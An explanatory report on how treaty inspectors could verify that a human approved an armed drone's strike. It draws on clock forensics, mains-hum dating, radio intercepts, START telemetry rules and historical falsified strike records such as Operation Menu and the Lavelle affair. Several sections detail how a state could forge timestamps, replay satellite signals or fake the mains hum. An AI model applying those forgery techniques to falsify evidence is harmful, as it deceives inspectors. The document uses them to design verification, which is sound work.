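Navigation satellites carry atomic clocks, and a cheap receiver can take the time from their signals to well within a millionth of a second. This would eliminate clock drift, but the host state owns the receiver and can feed it false signals. The format of the civilian signals is public, so a device called a simulator can imitate them. An enemy would have to broadcast the false signals and risk detection, but the host state can plug the simulator into the receiver's antenna cable.

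Signed satellite signals are harder to fabricate, and Europe's Galileo system already authenticates part of its civilian data this way. But a forger without the satellites' key can still record real signals and replay them late, which sets the receiver's clock behind. A state could use this to backdate an approval. If the console receives signals that are 3.9 seconds old, the lieutenant's press at 14:03:09.0 is stamped 14:03:05.1. Replay doesn't help a state post-date a shot, because the drone's clock would have to be ahead.

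A second clock inside the receiver would reveal a sudden jump of 3.9 seconds, so the forger would have to increase the delay gradually. If the receiver allows for as much drift as an ordinary quartz clock has, the forger can add about 1.7 seconds a day and finish in a little over two days. With an oven-controlled clock, the same shift would take about 12 years. The treaty body can also compare the console's time stamps with the times its hashes arrive. If hashes that normally arrive after half a second now seem to take 4.4 seconds, the console's clock is slow or its link is delayed.

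### Drift patterns as evidence

Clock drift can help inspectors too. Each quartz clock has its own rate, which changes with temperature and age. If the console sends its time with every hash, the treaty body gradually builds up a curve of that clock's drift.

Suppose the console's clock gains 0.05 seconds an hour. If someone sets it back 3.9 seconds to backdate an approval, the curve of its error drops by as much as it normally rises in 78 hours, then jumps back up when they restore the time. A forger who later rewrites the console's log has to remove both jumps and continue the old slope. If the air conditioning failed at noon, the forged curve also needs a bend at noon, because the curves of the other consoles in the room will have one.

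A program can produce a believable curve, and engineers who have the console can measure how its clock responds to heat. A log is much harder to forge if the treaty body already has the arrival times, because the forger can't change them and every entry has to agree with them. Without those times, a smooth curve is weak evidence that the log is genuine.

### Dating a film by the hum of the mains

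Audio and video recordings may contain unplanned evidence of when they were made, which comes from the power grid. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 or 60 cycles per second, depending on the country, and the frequency varies slightly as supply and demand change. These variations are the same across a grid at any given moment. Microphones pick them up as a faint hum, and cameras as a flicker in the lighting at twice the mains frequency. An analyst extracts the variations from a recording and looks for the same pattern in a log of the grid's frequency.

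An inspector could log the grid's frequency from a hotel room, without relying on the host state, if the hotel and the weapon console were on the same grid. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, recorded grid frequency with a small transformer and a computer plugged into a wall socket. The comparison wouldn't work for a control station in a truck with its own generator, because its recordings wouldn't carry the grid's frequency.

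Hua and colleagues tested how long a recording has to be to match it to the right place in a grid log. They cut pieces out of a log of the central Chinese grid, added heavy noise and tried to find where each piece belonged, counting answers within ten seconds as correct. Pieces of eight minutes or more always matched correctly, even against a log 1,000 times as long. Half-minute pieces matched correctly 70 percent of the time against a five-minute log, but only 20 percent of the time against a 50-minute log.

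The excerpt in an engagement record may last only a few seconds, and the frequency hardly changes in that time, so the excerpt couldn't show whether someone filmed the scene at 14:03 or at 14:20. To establish the time, the console would have to record the room's sound for the whole shift.

Newer methods can be more precise. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, recovered recording times to within about one second against a 24-hour log. That would be enough to detect a 3.9-second shift, but only 38 percent of their recordings had a usable hum. They also found that flicker alone doesn't show that a video is real, because generated videos flicker as strongly as real ones. Generated videos do lack the right flicker pattern. Two AI recreations of a scene from a 50-hertz grid both flickered as if the mains ran at 60.

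### Forging the hum

A forger can replace the power-grid hum in an audio recording. In *How Secure are Power Network Signature Based Time Stamps?*, Chuang, Garg and Wu (2012) filtered out a narrow band around 60 hertz from ten-minute recordings. In their example, the correlation with the grid log fell from 0.86 to −0.10, and listeners noticed no loss of quality. The researchers then filled the gap with the hum from another recording.

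The swap left traces at other frequencies. The hum also has overtones, and the variations at 60 and 180 hertz had a correlation of 0.66 in a genuine recording but averaged 0.02 when the two came from different recordings. A forger can change the overtones too. Chuang and colleagues also adjusted the loudness of the planted hum to hide the edges of the swap, but this blurred its pattern and reduced its correlation with the intended pattern from nearly 1 to about 0.6. They expect the contest between forgers and analysts to continue.

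A recorder that signs its files immediately would prevent this kind of editing, so the state would have to fake the mains hum in the room during recording. Its engineers could record the mains voltage all day as a precaution. For a re-enactment that evening, they could run the lamps and a small loudspeaker from an amplifier that reproduced the voltage from 14:03. Wyton and Rehman explicitly exclude an adversary who can add genuine hum from the right grid and time, as a host state could.

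A careless re-enactment may contain two hums. If the staff play the radio chatter from 14:03 over a loudspeaker, the new recording picks up both the hum in the old recording and the current hum in the room. Su, Garg and colleagues (2013), in *ENF Analysis on Recaptured Audio Recordings*, found what seem to be two hums in a digitized tape of President Kennedy's conversations, one of which disappears when the original tape ends. In their tests on 30-minute clips, they identified 95 percent of the re-recordings with no false alarms. Accuracy was lower for shorter clips, and a shielded room might keep out the second hum.

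### Several approvals for one shot

Even if a state must send a commitment before the shot, it can still fabricate an approval afterward by committing to many approvals in advance. The forum post *An interesting scam involving timestamps* describes this trick with stock prices. A company writes about a billion predictions each day, one for every combination of rises and falls in 30 stocks, and time-stamps them all. The next day it reveals only the correct one. *Bitcoin as a Platform*, a lecture on digital currency, makes the general point that a time stamp proves foresight only if the author didn't stamp other predictions too.

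The drone in the example may be watching 40 vehicles. Before it picks one, a program on the console prepares an approval for each. The program hashes the approvals, then hashes the results together in pairs until a single hash is left, which it sends to the treaty body. Whichever vehicle the drone destroys, the state can later produce a matching approval from before the shot, along with the few intermediate hashes that connect it to the deposited hash, without ever mentioning the other 39 approvals.

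A strict format prevents the state from hiding many records behind one hash. If the treaty defines the deposit as the hash of exactly one complete record, inspectors can recompute it from that record alone and refuse any intermediate hashes. The state would then have to make 40 separate deposits.

The counter in the signing device would expose approvals signed in bulk. If a state signed 40 at once, numbered 212 to 251, an inspector who received approval 230 could ask to see 229 and 231. A few unused approvals are normal, because an honest operator sometimes approves an attack and then cancels it, but 39 from the same second, each for a different vehicle, would be suspicious. The state could spread the approvals over 40 devices so that each counter rose by only one, so the treaty body needs a list of all signing devices and has to read every counter.

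The state could also refuse to open the other approvals. *sealed predictions a solution* describes a website that deals with this by not letting users delete their sealed predictions and by publishing all of them on set dates. Armed forces won't publish every approval, but they could agree to open all deposits from the minute around any shot that inspectors select. Inspectors could also compare the total number of approvals with the number of shots and recorded cancellations.

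### Frauds with correct times

A program that inserts the approval during the attack passes all of these tests. At 14:03:05.1 it enters the command with the current beacon value, and the treaty body has the hash at 14:03:05.6. The clocks and the hum are right, and there is only one approval. A prepared replay of an old button press also passes if the program can get a new signature for it and adapt the film to the lamp.

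Complicit operators and hollow approvals pass too, because the press really did come before the shot.

All of these frauds need a working link, because the console has to send its commitment before the drone fires. If the drone fires while the enemy is jamming the link, no one can produce that commitment afterwards.

Post-dating the shot can still make a late approval appear to come first if nobody outside the host state timed the attack. Suppose the drone's clock is set 3.9 seconds fast, so a launch at 14:03:07.4 is recorded at 14:03:11.3. If the approval is made at 14:03:09.0 and the treaty body receives its hash at 14:03:09.5, the hash appears to have arrived 1.8 seconds before the launch, although it arrived 2.1 seconds after.

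## Comparing the record with intercepts and other outside evidence

To expose a post-dated shot, an inspector needs the time of the impact and the length of the missile's flight.

### Timing the explosion

Suppose a shop's security camera faced away from the road and recorded only the sound of the explosion, at 14:03:21.5. The shop is 1.4 kilometers from the burned truck. Sound travels about 340 meters a second, so the truck exploded 4.1 seconds earlier, at 14:03:17.4. If the inspector has the air temperature wrong by ten degrees, the result shifts by less than a tenth of a second. The camera's clock is a bigger source of error because it may be minutes off. Someone has to check it against an accurate clock soon after the attack, or find another sound on the recording whose time is known from a more accurate clock.

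The missile's flight time depends on the drone's distance from the truck. If the record puts that distance at three kilometers and the missile averages 300 meters a second, the flight takes ten seconds. The post-dated record leaves only 6.1 seconds, so the state would have to change the drone's recorded position to within about 1.8 kilometers of the truck. The truck would then look too small in the drone's video for that distance.

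Satellite photographs usually give a much wider range of times. One may show the truck intact at 11:20 and the next a wreck at 15:40. Shadows in a bystander's video can narrow the range to several minutes, because the sun moves about a quarter of a degree a minute. That is precise enough to reveal that a record has the wrong hour, but not that it is wrong by 3.9 seconds.

Against a backdated approval, the inspector needs a recording of the radio link instead.

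### What an encrypted link reveals

Armed forces have good reason to encrypt their drone links. *Game of Drones* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Hezbollah intercepted unencrypted video from an Israeli drone in 1997 and learned of a commando raid in Lebanon, in which 12 Israeli soldiers died.

Encryption hides the content of a transmission, but a listener can still record when the transmitter was on, which frequency it used, and often the size of each data packet. Several listeners together can also locate the transmitter. Radio waves travel 300 meters per microsecond, so if a burst reaches one receiver 10 microseconds before another, the transmitter is three kilometers closer to the first. This places the transmitter somewhere on a curve. A third receiver gives a second curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. If the record names a console at a northern base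 but the signals came from the south, the state needs to explain the discrepancy.

Counting packets reveals little about what the operator did. *PiNcH* (2019), a study of drone detection, recorded the link between a small commercial drone and its controller. The controller sent about 36 percent of the traffic and received about 58 percent, whether the drone held steady or the pilot kept moving the sticks.

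The drone's video reveals more, even when encrypted, because the packet sizes depend on how much the scene changes. To save capacity, video software sends a complete picture only occasionally and otherwise sends just the changes, so a changing scene produces larger packets than a still one. Nassi and colleagues used this to find out what a consumer drone was filming. They caused a visible change at a house or near a person and looked for its effect on the encrypted stream.

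An exploding truck should have a similar effect without anyone arranging it. An intercept of the video link might therefore show when the explosion happened, or even when the launch flash did. An inspector could also compare the packet sizes with the video in the engagement record. If the state had replaced the video, the sizes probably wouldn't match. But the comparison can't expose a false approval added to genuine video, and the state can defeat it by padding every packet to the same size.

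### Constant-rate and fibre-optic links

Suppose the console sends one packet of 1,000 bytes every 20 milliseconds, all day. Most packets contain random filler, and a command replaces the filler in one of them. After encryption, they all look alike. A listener records 50 packets in the second after 14:03:05.0 whether the lieutenant pressed the button, a program inserted the command, or no command was sent.

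Sending at a constant rate takes little extra bandwidth for commands but much more for video, because the link must always run at the highest rate the video may need. If the video averages two megabits a second and peaks at six, the link has to carry six throughout. An honest state may still want a constant rate so that changes in traffic don't warn the enemy, so inspectors can't treat it as a sign of cheating.

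An interruption is easier to see on a link that sends packets at a constant rate. At 50 packets per second, a three-second silence means that 150 packets are missing and that no command passed over the link in that time. On a link that transmits only when there is data to send, three seconds of silence is normal.

Some small attack drones unreel a thin optical fibre behind them and receive commands through it as light. This leaves almost nothing to intercept, because the fibre gives off no useful radio signal and an enemy would have to reach it during the flight to tap it. The fibre left on the ground shows that the drone had a link and points towards the launch site, but it holds no trace of the commands.

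A drone that patrols a road for hours can't easily trail a fibre, but a fibre may connect its control station to the radio mast. The lieutenant could then be many kilometers from the mast. An intercept would locate the mast but wouldn't show whether anyone was at the console.

### A command on a dead link

Suppose three receivers outside the host state's control monitored the drone's radio channel and found it silent from 14:02:40 to 14:03:30. According to the record, the console sent the command over that channel at 14:03:05.1. If the receivers were working and their clocks were right, that entry is false.

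The silence may also show that the machine chose the target, which proof of a re-enactment can't do. Outside evidence contradicts the record most strongly when it shows that nobody at the console could have seen the truck and approved the attack before the missile left. This would be true if the truck first came into view at 14:03:01 and the drone had no other link.

Jamming is weaker evidence than silence, because a listener who hears only the jammer can't tell whether the console was transmitting too. The drone may also have received the console's signal when the listener couldn't. Suppose the console transmits with 10 watts from 40 kilometers away from the drone, and the jammer with 100 watts from 20 kilometers. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so at the drone the jammer is 10 × 2² = 40 times as strong. But if the drone's antenna weakens signals from the jammer's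 direction by a factor of 100, the command arrives 2.5 times as strong as the jamming.

The jammer may instead have blocked the command without blocking the video. In that case, the lieutenant saw the truck and pressed the button in good faith at 14:03:05.1, but the command never arrived and the drone fired anyway. Her approval was genuine, but it can't have caused the shot. The drone's glass box should show this, because it would have no record of her command.

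If no command was intercepted on the monitored channel, the most obvious innocent explanation is that it was sent over a second link. A drone may carry both an ordinary radio and a satellite antenna, and switch when one fails. A narrow beam to a satellite is hard to intercept away from the ground station. SIPRI's *Verification*, a study from the 1980s, lists low-power, highly directional transmitters among the ways to hide missile test data. Inspectors should therefore ask the state which link carried the command before showing it the intercept, since it could otherwise name a link that nobody was monitoring. Ideally, the record would already identify the link, and the drone's glass box would log which antenna received the command.

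The operator may also have approved the attack before the drone took off or lost contact. For example, the lieutenant may have picked out this truck at 13:55 in another aircraft's video, and the drone then attacked it during the blackout. That would count as authorization, though approval to attack any rocket launcher on the road would not, because the drone would still choose the target. An accurate record of the earlier decision would list the approval at 13:55, so a state that sealed a record with an approval at 14:03:05.1 can't use this explanation without admitting that the record is wrong.

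### Missile telemetry under START

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Each side could intercept the other's telemetry and use it to check compliance with limits on missiles, unless the other encrypted it. According to the SIPRI study, the Soviet Union began encrypting in the 1970s after learning through espionage how good American monitoring was. An internal NSA history records that in late 1982 the Soviets encrypted 95 percent of the telemetry from one test. American intelligence considered anything above 70 percent enough to deny it the ability to monitor compliance. In 1983 the Reagan administration decided to encrypt the telemetry of future American long-range missiles too.

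START, the treaty the two countries signed in 1991, restored access. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it required each side to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted, with limited exceptions, and to give the other side copies of its tapes. A side that had recorded the other's broadcast could compare its recording with the tape it received.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing side had 50 days to deliver the tapes and had to list any gaps against a time standard, explaining them where possible. The other side then had 45 days to complain about missing or poor data, and the testing side had 30 days to answer. A weapons treaty could similarly require the host state to list every interruption of its link when it hands over the record, so that it can't wait to see which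 ones others noticed before deciding which to report.

The analysis also covers warheads that lose radio contact, much as a drone can. When a warhead re-enters the atmosphere, hot gas around it blocks its radio, so it may record its measurements on board. Where possible, it had to broadcast other measurements before and after the blackout, and to broadcast some of the recorded ones once the blackout ended. These broadcasts helped the other side verify the tape. A drone could likewise transmit part of its log when it regains contact, before staff can edit it. Software on the drone could still have falsified the log before then.

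START's rules applied to peacetime tests, yet Russia still argued during the talks on the next treaty that it should no longer have to share its telemetry. No armed force will leave a weapon's control link unencrypted in war, but a force could give inspectors the encryption key a year later. They could then decrypt an intercept, separate real messages from the filler on a constant-rate link, and look for the command.

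A state can pass off an intercepted filler message as an order to engage only if it used the right kind of encryption, such as a one-time pad. A one-time pad uses a random key as long as the message, and both encryption and decryption flip each bit where the key has a 1. For any intercept, every message of the same length therefore has a key that would produce it. Suppose that 0000 means filler, 1111 means "engage", and a listener intercepts 1011. The true key is 1011, which decrypts the intercept to 0000. But the state can claim that the key was 0100, which decrypts it to 1111.

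This trick fails when the key is fixed at 256 bits and the message is longer. A signed command of 1,000 bytes has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible messages but only 2^256 keys. For a good cipher, the chance that at least one false key turns the intercept into a particular chosen message is about one in 2^7744. The treaty should therefore ban one-time pads on these links or require the state to deposit a hash of the key in advance. The state should also change keys often, so that disclosing one doesn't expose a whole day's traffic.

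### What the flight 007 tapes proved

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The Soviet news agency first reported that an unidentified plane had ignored queries and continued on its way. But Japanese and American stations had recorded the fighter pilot's radio transmissions, and on September 5 President Reagan played part of the tape on television. The Soviets admitted the shooting the next day.

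On the tape, a pilot reported that he had launched a missile and destroyed the target. The tape didn't show what he thought the target was. Reagan said there was "definite proof" that the Soviets had intentionally shot down a civilian plane. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*, American intelligence had concluded by the second day that the Soviets thought they were chasing a US reconnaissance aircraft.

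Years later, people still disagreed about whether the Soviets had known the plane was an airliner. The NSA history calls the administration's insistence that nobody could have mistaken it a wrong value judgment, but attributes that insistence to nothing more sinister than "righteous wrath". Alvin Snyder, who made the video that the United States showed at the United Nations, was harsher. He said the government had deliberately distorted the information behind the video, according to Green Left's *US hid evidence on shooting down of Korean airliner*, an article in an activist newspaper. Hughes (1996), in *Revisiting Korean Airlines Flight 007*, a column by a former assistant secretary of state, took the pilot's own account as confirmation that the Soviets did know. An inspector with a perfect recording of the lieutenant's command would find it just as hard to establish whether she had made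 a judgment about the truck.

The Americans also had to correct their transcript. At the United Nations, Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick said that nothing indicated the pilot had tried to communicate with the airliner or signal it to land. On September 9 the chief of the Soviet general staff said that the pilot had fired cannon bursts. By September 11 the State Department had released a revised transcript in which the pilot reports firing them. Senator Howard Baker said on CBS News' *Face the Nation* (1983) that specialists had found the words after enhancing the tape by computer. The pilot later said that his shells had no tracers and were invisible in the dark. The bursts therefore gave the airliner's crew little warning, but the first transcript had omitted a fact in the Soviet Union's favor.

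Better evidence came a decade later, when Russia handed over original tapes from the Soviet command centers. ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, had a Canadian government laboratory read them in 1993, and they matched the pilots' transmissions that Japanese and American stations had monitored. The Soviets had also recovered the airliner's flight recorders about two months after the attack, which was kept secret until 1992. NSA's *KAL-007* (1997) states that the recorders completely corroborated the American version. NSA was an interested party, but the match between tapes from opposing sides is strong evidence that both sets were genuine.

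The investigators aligned the cockpit recording with Tokyo time using 37 radio transmissions to or from a Tokyo ground station. Inspectors could align an intercept with an engagement record in the same way if both contain the same transmissions. One of the Japanese tapes also had an innocent gap of about four minutes. Japan's representatives explained that an operator had probably stopped the recorder to replay an unclear message.

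### Misread messages in the Gulf of Tonkin

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox. Two nights later the Maddox and a second destroyer reported another attack, and President Johnson ordered air strikes in response. NSA historian Hanyok reviewed the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* and concluded that the second attack never happened.

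The first error was in an American listening post's warning of a possible attack on the destroyers. The post had intercepted part of a message about preparing boats for "military operations," but the message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase could also mean a long movement or voyage. A second listening post translated the same message as an order about refueling, but gave its report a lower priority, and the report came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. The boats were busy with a salvage operation, and two of them were too badly damaged to move on their own.

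After the shooting, the NSA combined two separate messages into one translation that seemed to be North Vietnam's report on the battle. A listening post had translated one line as "we sacrificed two comrades", which the NSA changed to two ships. The original Vietnamese text is missing, so nobody can check why. The timing was also wrong for a report on the battle. The sender filed the message about an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Allowing for the time needed to write, encrypt and relay it, Hanyok reckons that someone probably composed it before the supposed battle or just as it began.

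Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence for the attack, two of which came from this translation. The NSA left nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of its reports. Hanyok found no manufactured evidence. He blames analytic errors and a wish to support the Navy's account. NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a reply by the agency's policy director, calls his argument against the second attack convincing but tries to refute some of his statements. Hanyok answered it in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

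Hanyok's conclusion relies partly on the absence of intercepts, as an accusation against the drone's owner would. The Americans intercepted no orders for an attack on August 4 and no reports of one. This absence is persuasive because the same listeners had intercepted such messages during the real attack two days earlier, and they logged no change in North Vietnamese radio procedures that might have hidden new ones.

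An inspector should apply the same test to the silent channel at 14:03. If the accuser's receivers picked up the control link in 190 of 200 earlier attacks by the same unit, they miss about one in 20, and one silence is only moderate evidence. If they have never recorded this unit before, the silence is very weak evidence.

### Captured drones

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that inspectors should examine the drones that armies lose in large numbers. A recovered drone may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. (The essay also treats unusually fast reactions and large swarms as signs of autonomy.)

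The most useful fact to establish is whether the drone could receive commands. If it had no radio receiver and no fibre connection, nobody could have sent it an approval in flight, although an operator may still have chosen the target before launch. A working receiver is much weaker evidence of how the attack was approved, because the drone may have attacked without using it.

Kallenborn also considers the absence of a specialized AI chip strong evidence that a drone can't operate autonomously. That inference seems too strong, since an ordinary processor can run simple target recognition. The same essay mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

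The log is more useful if the drone carries a glass box. Suppose the enemy shoots down drone 17 in August, two months after the attack on the truck. Its box should contain a sealed entry for the shot at 14:03:07.4 and the console's identifier, recorded just afterwards. If the identifier is missing or differs from the one in the host state's engagement record, the inspector has a contradiction that the host state can no longer fix. Many drones will yield nothing, however, because some destroy themselves and others are encrypted. Kallenborn also points out that investigators have ready reference data for commercial models but not for military ones.

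The enemy that captured the drone also has a motive to tamper with it, and its engineers could remove the receiver or rewrite the flight log. Removing the receiver would leave empty mounts, unused connectors and the software written to operate it, and inspectors could compare the drone with others of the same model. Log entries signed by the glass box are harder to forge, because the captor doesn't have the key. To judge the rest of the evidence, inspectors need to know who has handled the drone since it came down.

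### What to ask for before relying on an intercept

A recording of silence is easier to forge than a recording of a transmission. To make the drone's channel seem dead at 14:03:05.1, the accuser only has to cut out a short burst and fill the gap with noise, without breaking any encryption. Inspectors should therefore hold the accuser to much the same standards as the host state.

| Request | What it helps to detect |
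|---|---|
| The original recording, covering a wide band of frequencies | Cuts that also damaged other stations' signals |
| Everything the accuser recorded on the channel for hours before and after | Selection of the few passages that fit the accusation |
| The receiver's position, settings and maintenance log | A receiver that was off, out of range or on the wrong frequency |
| A recording from another owner's receiver | Forgery by one state, and local interference |
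| The words in the original language, with two independent translations | Mistranslation and merged messages |
| A hash that the accuser deposited soon after the recording | Changes made after the dispute began |

The last request requires preparation. A state that monitors its enemy's drones could send the treaty body one hash for each hour of recordings, long before anyone knows which attack will matter. Sending hashes early is especially important if the host state later hands over its encryption key. Anyone who has an ordinary shared key can produce new transmissions that decrypt perfectly, so an intercept whose hash is sent after the disclosure proves nothing. An early hash doesn't rule out forgery before it was sent, so a second owner's recording is still needed.

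The host state should hand over its record, name the link that carried the command, and list any gaps before the inspectors open the intercept. Otherwise it can adapt its explanation to what the intercept shows. The accuser should not see the record first either, because it would then know which second of the intercept to cut.

Owners of intercepts often have good reasons to refuse to release them. At the United Nations, the United States played the Japanese recording of flight 007 because it was clearer than its own. According to *Back in Time* (2006), an article in the NSA newsletter SIDtoday, this revealed that the two countries' listening agencies worked together, and the Japanese agency then received instructions that restricted it in later cases. An enemy that learns what others can hear may also change its equipment, as the Soviet Union did with its telemetry.

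Confidential inspection would remove part of this risk. The State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* explains that START barred each side from publishing the telemetry it received from the other without agreement. A treaty body could promise the same and send two or three technicians to examine the recording at the owner's premises. They would still need the original, with enough of the hours before and after the intercept to search for cuts. If the owner refuses, the inspectors can use the owner's tip to decide which engagement record to open, but they should leave the intercept out of their findings.

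## Questioning operators and hearing informants

A silent radio channel may show that no command reached the drone, but not who had the record falsified. The lieutenant, the engineers and the clerks who file reports may know. In two cases from the Vietnam War, neither involving autonomous weapons, insiders exposed false strike records that the US Air Force had produced.

### Operation Menu

In March 1969 President Nixon ordered B-52 bombers to attack North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. The North Vietnamese knew about the bombing but could hardly protest, because they denied being in Cambodia. Nixon wanted to keep the raids secret from Congress and the press. By May 1970 the bombers had flown 3,875 missions under the name Operation Menu, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). Eisenberg's *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman*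 (2024) gives 3,695.

The bombers took off as if for targets in South Vietnam, and a radar station at Bien Hoa then guided them across the border. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought the real targets in a plain envelope to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the station's radar crews. His crews calculated the new coordinates and sent them to the bombers that night. Afterwards Knight burned every paper that showed the real locations, and the report on the strike gave the coordinates of the original targets in South Vietnam. Eisenberg recounts that Knight then phoned an official in Saigon whose name he didn't know and said, "The ball game is over."

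A few officials received the true results through separate channels. The Pentagon kept two sets of records because it needed to know how many hours the bombers had flown in order to supply fuel, bombs and spare parts. On its final run, each bomber passed over or near its official target, so the false report matched most of the route. The Pentagon later told Congress that people who did not know the secret could not have distinguished these flights from others.

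Knight's misgivings about the reports led to two bad ratings. The Air Force passed him over for promotion, and he resigned. In December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire, a critic of the Pentagon, who forwarded the letter to Senator Harold Hughes of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

In March 1973 the committee asked the Defense Department for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The report it received mentioned no B-52 attacks before May 1970. In July, Hughes put the question directly to General George Brown, who had commanded the Air Force in Vietnam in 1969 and now needed the committee's approval for a new post. Brown asked for a closed session and confirmed the raids. Four days later the secretary of defense acknowledged them.

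The staff who compiled the March report may have copied the false entries in good faith, since even the secretary of the Air Force had not known about the raids. An inspector who asks a defense ministry for "all records" could likewise receive false entries from staff who believe them. Knight's letter was valuable because Hughes learned from it exactly what to ask.

### The Lavelle affair

The United States stopped its regular bombing of North Vietnam in 1968 but kept sending reconnaissance aircraft, escorted by fighters. The fighters could attack a missile or gun site in the southern part of the country if it fired at American aircraft or "was activated against" them, for instance by tracking them with its radar. The Air Force called this protective reaction.

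General John Lavelle took command of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, in the summer of 1971. According to the Air Force's inspector general, his aircraft flew 28 missions that broke these rules between November and March. Those missions involved 147 individual flights (sorties), out of roughly 25,000 in the same period. Clodfelter (2016) notes in *Violating Reality* that the Senate hearings listed 24 missions and 137 sorties, while Lavelle thought the true number of missions was below 20.

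The false reports of enemy fire began with a raid on the airfield at Dong Hoi on January 23, 1972. Lavelle was in the control room when the lead pilot radioed that he had hit the target and met no enemy reaction. Lavelle told his staff that they could not report "no reaction", because the Air Force had authority only to react. His director of operations, General Alton Slay, passed this instruction on to Colonel Charles Gabriel, whose wing at Udorn in Thailand flew most of the missions.

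Two days later Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn, questioned a crew who had met no enemy fire but had orders to report some. His supervisor told him to make something up and "make it look real", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle* (2006). Franks wrote that the enemy had fired 10 to 15 rounds from a 23-millimeter gun. In other reports, staff also invented the target, its coordinates and the damage.

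On February 25 Franks sent a one-page letter to Senator Hughes, who later received Knight's letter too. Franks asked whether the falsification was "legal and proper", as Harrington quotes in *Exposing falsified Vietnam War documents*. The letter reached General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, on March 8. Ryan sent the inspector general to Southeast Asia the next day and had the findings by March 23.

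The investigation was quick partly because a second set of reports existed. After these strikes, Gabriel's wing sent Slay a special message that bypassed the normal distribution centers and listed, in Ryan's words, "what we really hit". At the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Unauthorized Bombing of Military Targets in North Vietnam* (1972), Ryan described four strikes whose ordinary reports named antiaircraft guns as the target. Three had hit trucks, and the fourth had hit a missile transporter and fuel drums. Nobody had compared the two sets of reports for the other 24 missions, so the total number of false reports is unknown.

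The hearing also showed that the Defense Department was still giving Congress information from the false reports two months after the Air Force had forced Lavelle out over them. The department had given the committee a secret list of the 28 missions. When Ryan mentioned trucks, Representative Otis Pike replied that the list contained none. Ryan looked at it and said that it apparently gave the targets as staff had falsely reported them.

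### What Lavelle ordered

Ryan removed Lavelle from command, and Lavelle chose to retire. The Senate Armed Services Committee found that Lavelle had ordered unauthorized strikes and false reports. It voted 14 to 2 to keep him at the rank of major general, two stars below his rank in Saigon.

The military historian Mark Clodfelter disputes both findings in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (2026). He argues that the rules covered the strikes because North Vietnam had connected its long-range radars to its missile sites. This let missile crews wait until the last moment to switch on their own radar, which gave pilots little or no warning. Lavelle concluded that the whole system was "activated against" every American aircraft over the country. Nixon also wanted a broad reading of the rules. On February 3 he told the ambassador to South Vietnam that the American commander there, General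 Creighton Abrams, could attack missile sites but should keep quiet about it.

Clodfelter's main evidence about the reports is the form staff filled in, the OPREP-4, which a computer read from punch cards. It allowed four kinds of enemy reaction: missiles, antiaircraft guns, small arms and fighters. Lavelle said he had wanted his staff to report a hostile reaction by radar, but the form had no such option. Staff who could not report "no reaction" had to pick one of the four, and they chose guns. Lavelle said he had never seen the form before the inspector general showed it to him. Clodfelter adds that Lavelle's superiors received accurate summaries, and that the Defense Department's top lawyer could prove the absence of enemy fire on only one mission, the January raid on Dong Hoi.

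Clodfelter's argument is stronger on the strikes than on the reports. The lack of a radar option explains why an analyst chose "guns" as the enemy's reaction, but it doesn't explain why trucks appeared as a gun site. Slay testified that Lavelle knew the reports would show a reaction whether or not one had occurred. Lavelle told the House committee that the false reports resulted from his instruction, though he denied ordering anyone to falsify them. Asked whether the truth about the truck strikes had gone to anyone except a computer, he said no, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that his superiors were fully informed. Even on the strikes, he conceded that his reading was "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules".

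Official opinion has shifted only partly in Lavelle's favor. A review led by a former FBI director reported in 2015 that Lavelle had served honorably before he became a four-star general, but did not extend that judgement to his time in Vietnam. Congress later raised his retired rank by one star. Clodfelter objects that neither the review nor Congress used documents that were secret until late 2015.

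### Who needs the true version

Both operations kept accurate information because someone needed it. The Pentagon needed it to supply the bombers, and Lavelle wanted the real damage in his database. An inspector should therefore ask who in the host state would need to know that a machine had chosen the target.

The engineers who maintain the target recognition on the drone in the example are a better source than its ammunition and fuel records. To find out how often the software is right, they need a list of the attacks in which it chose the target. The shot at 14:03:07.4 may be on that list, with a note that the truck really was a rocket launcher, while the engagement record lists the choice as the lieutenant's. The ammunition and fuel records probably won't help, because the drone uses one missile whether or not the lieutenant approves the attack.

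The state won't hand over such a list willingly, but inspectors may be able to tell that a second report exists. The special messages from Udorn generally went out within a day of the strike. If a drone unit sends its headquarters one message after most attacks but two after others, inspectors can ask what the second one contains. To notice this pattern, they would need the log of all messages, including those that bypass the usual distribution, and not just a folder of reports.

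A second set of records can have an innocent purpose. Armed forces often send a full account to a few people and a shorter one to everyone else. The two versions are evidence of fabrication only when they contradict each other, for example about who chose the target.

### Forms that force a false entry

The software that creates engagement records may require an operator's name and an approval time before it saves one. If a drone fires on its own because of a fault, an honest clerk has no correct entry to make. The easiest solution is to enter the name of whoever was on duty and a time shortly before the shot. Nobody has to order the clerk to do this, and after a few months it may be routine.

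Inspectors can test, without seeing secret data, whether a state's system allows operators to record an attack that nobody approved. They ask for a blank form, or a console in training mode, and try to enter such an attack. If they can't, the forms the state has already filed are weak evidence of human approval. A treaty could require options for "no operator approval" and "unknown", and a free text field for everything else.

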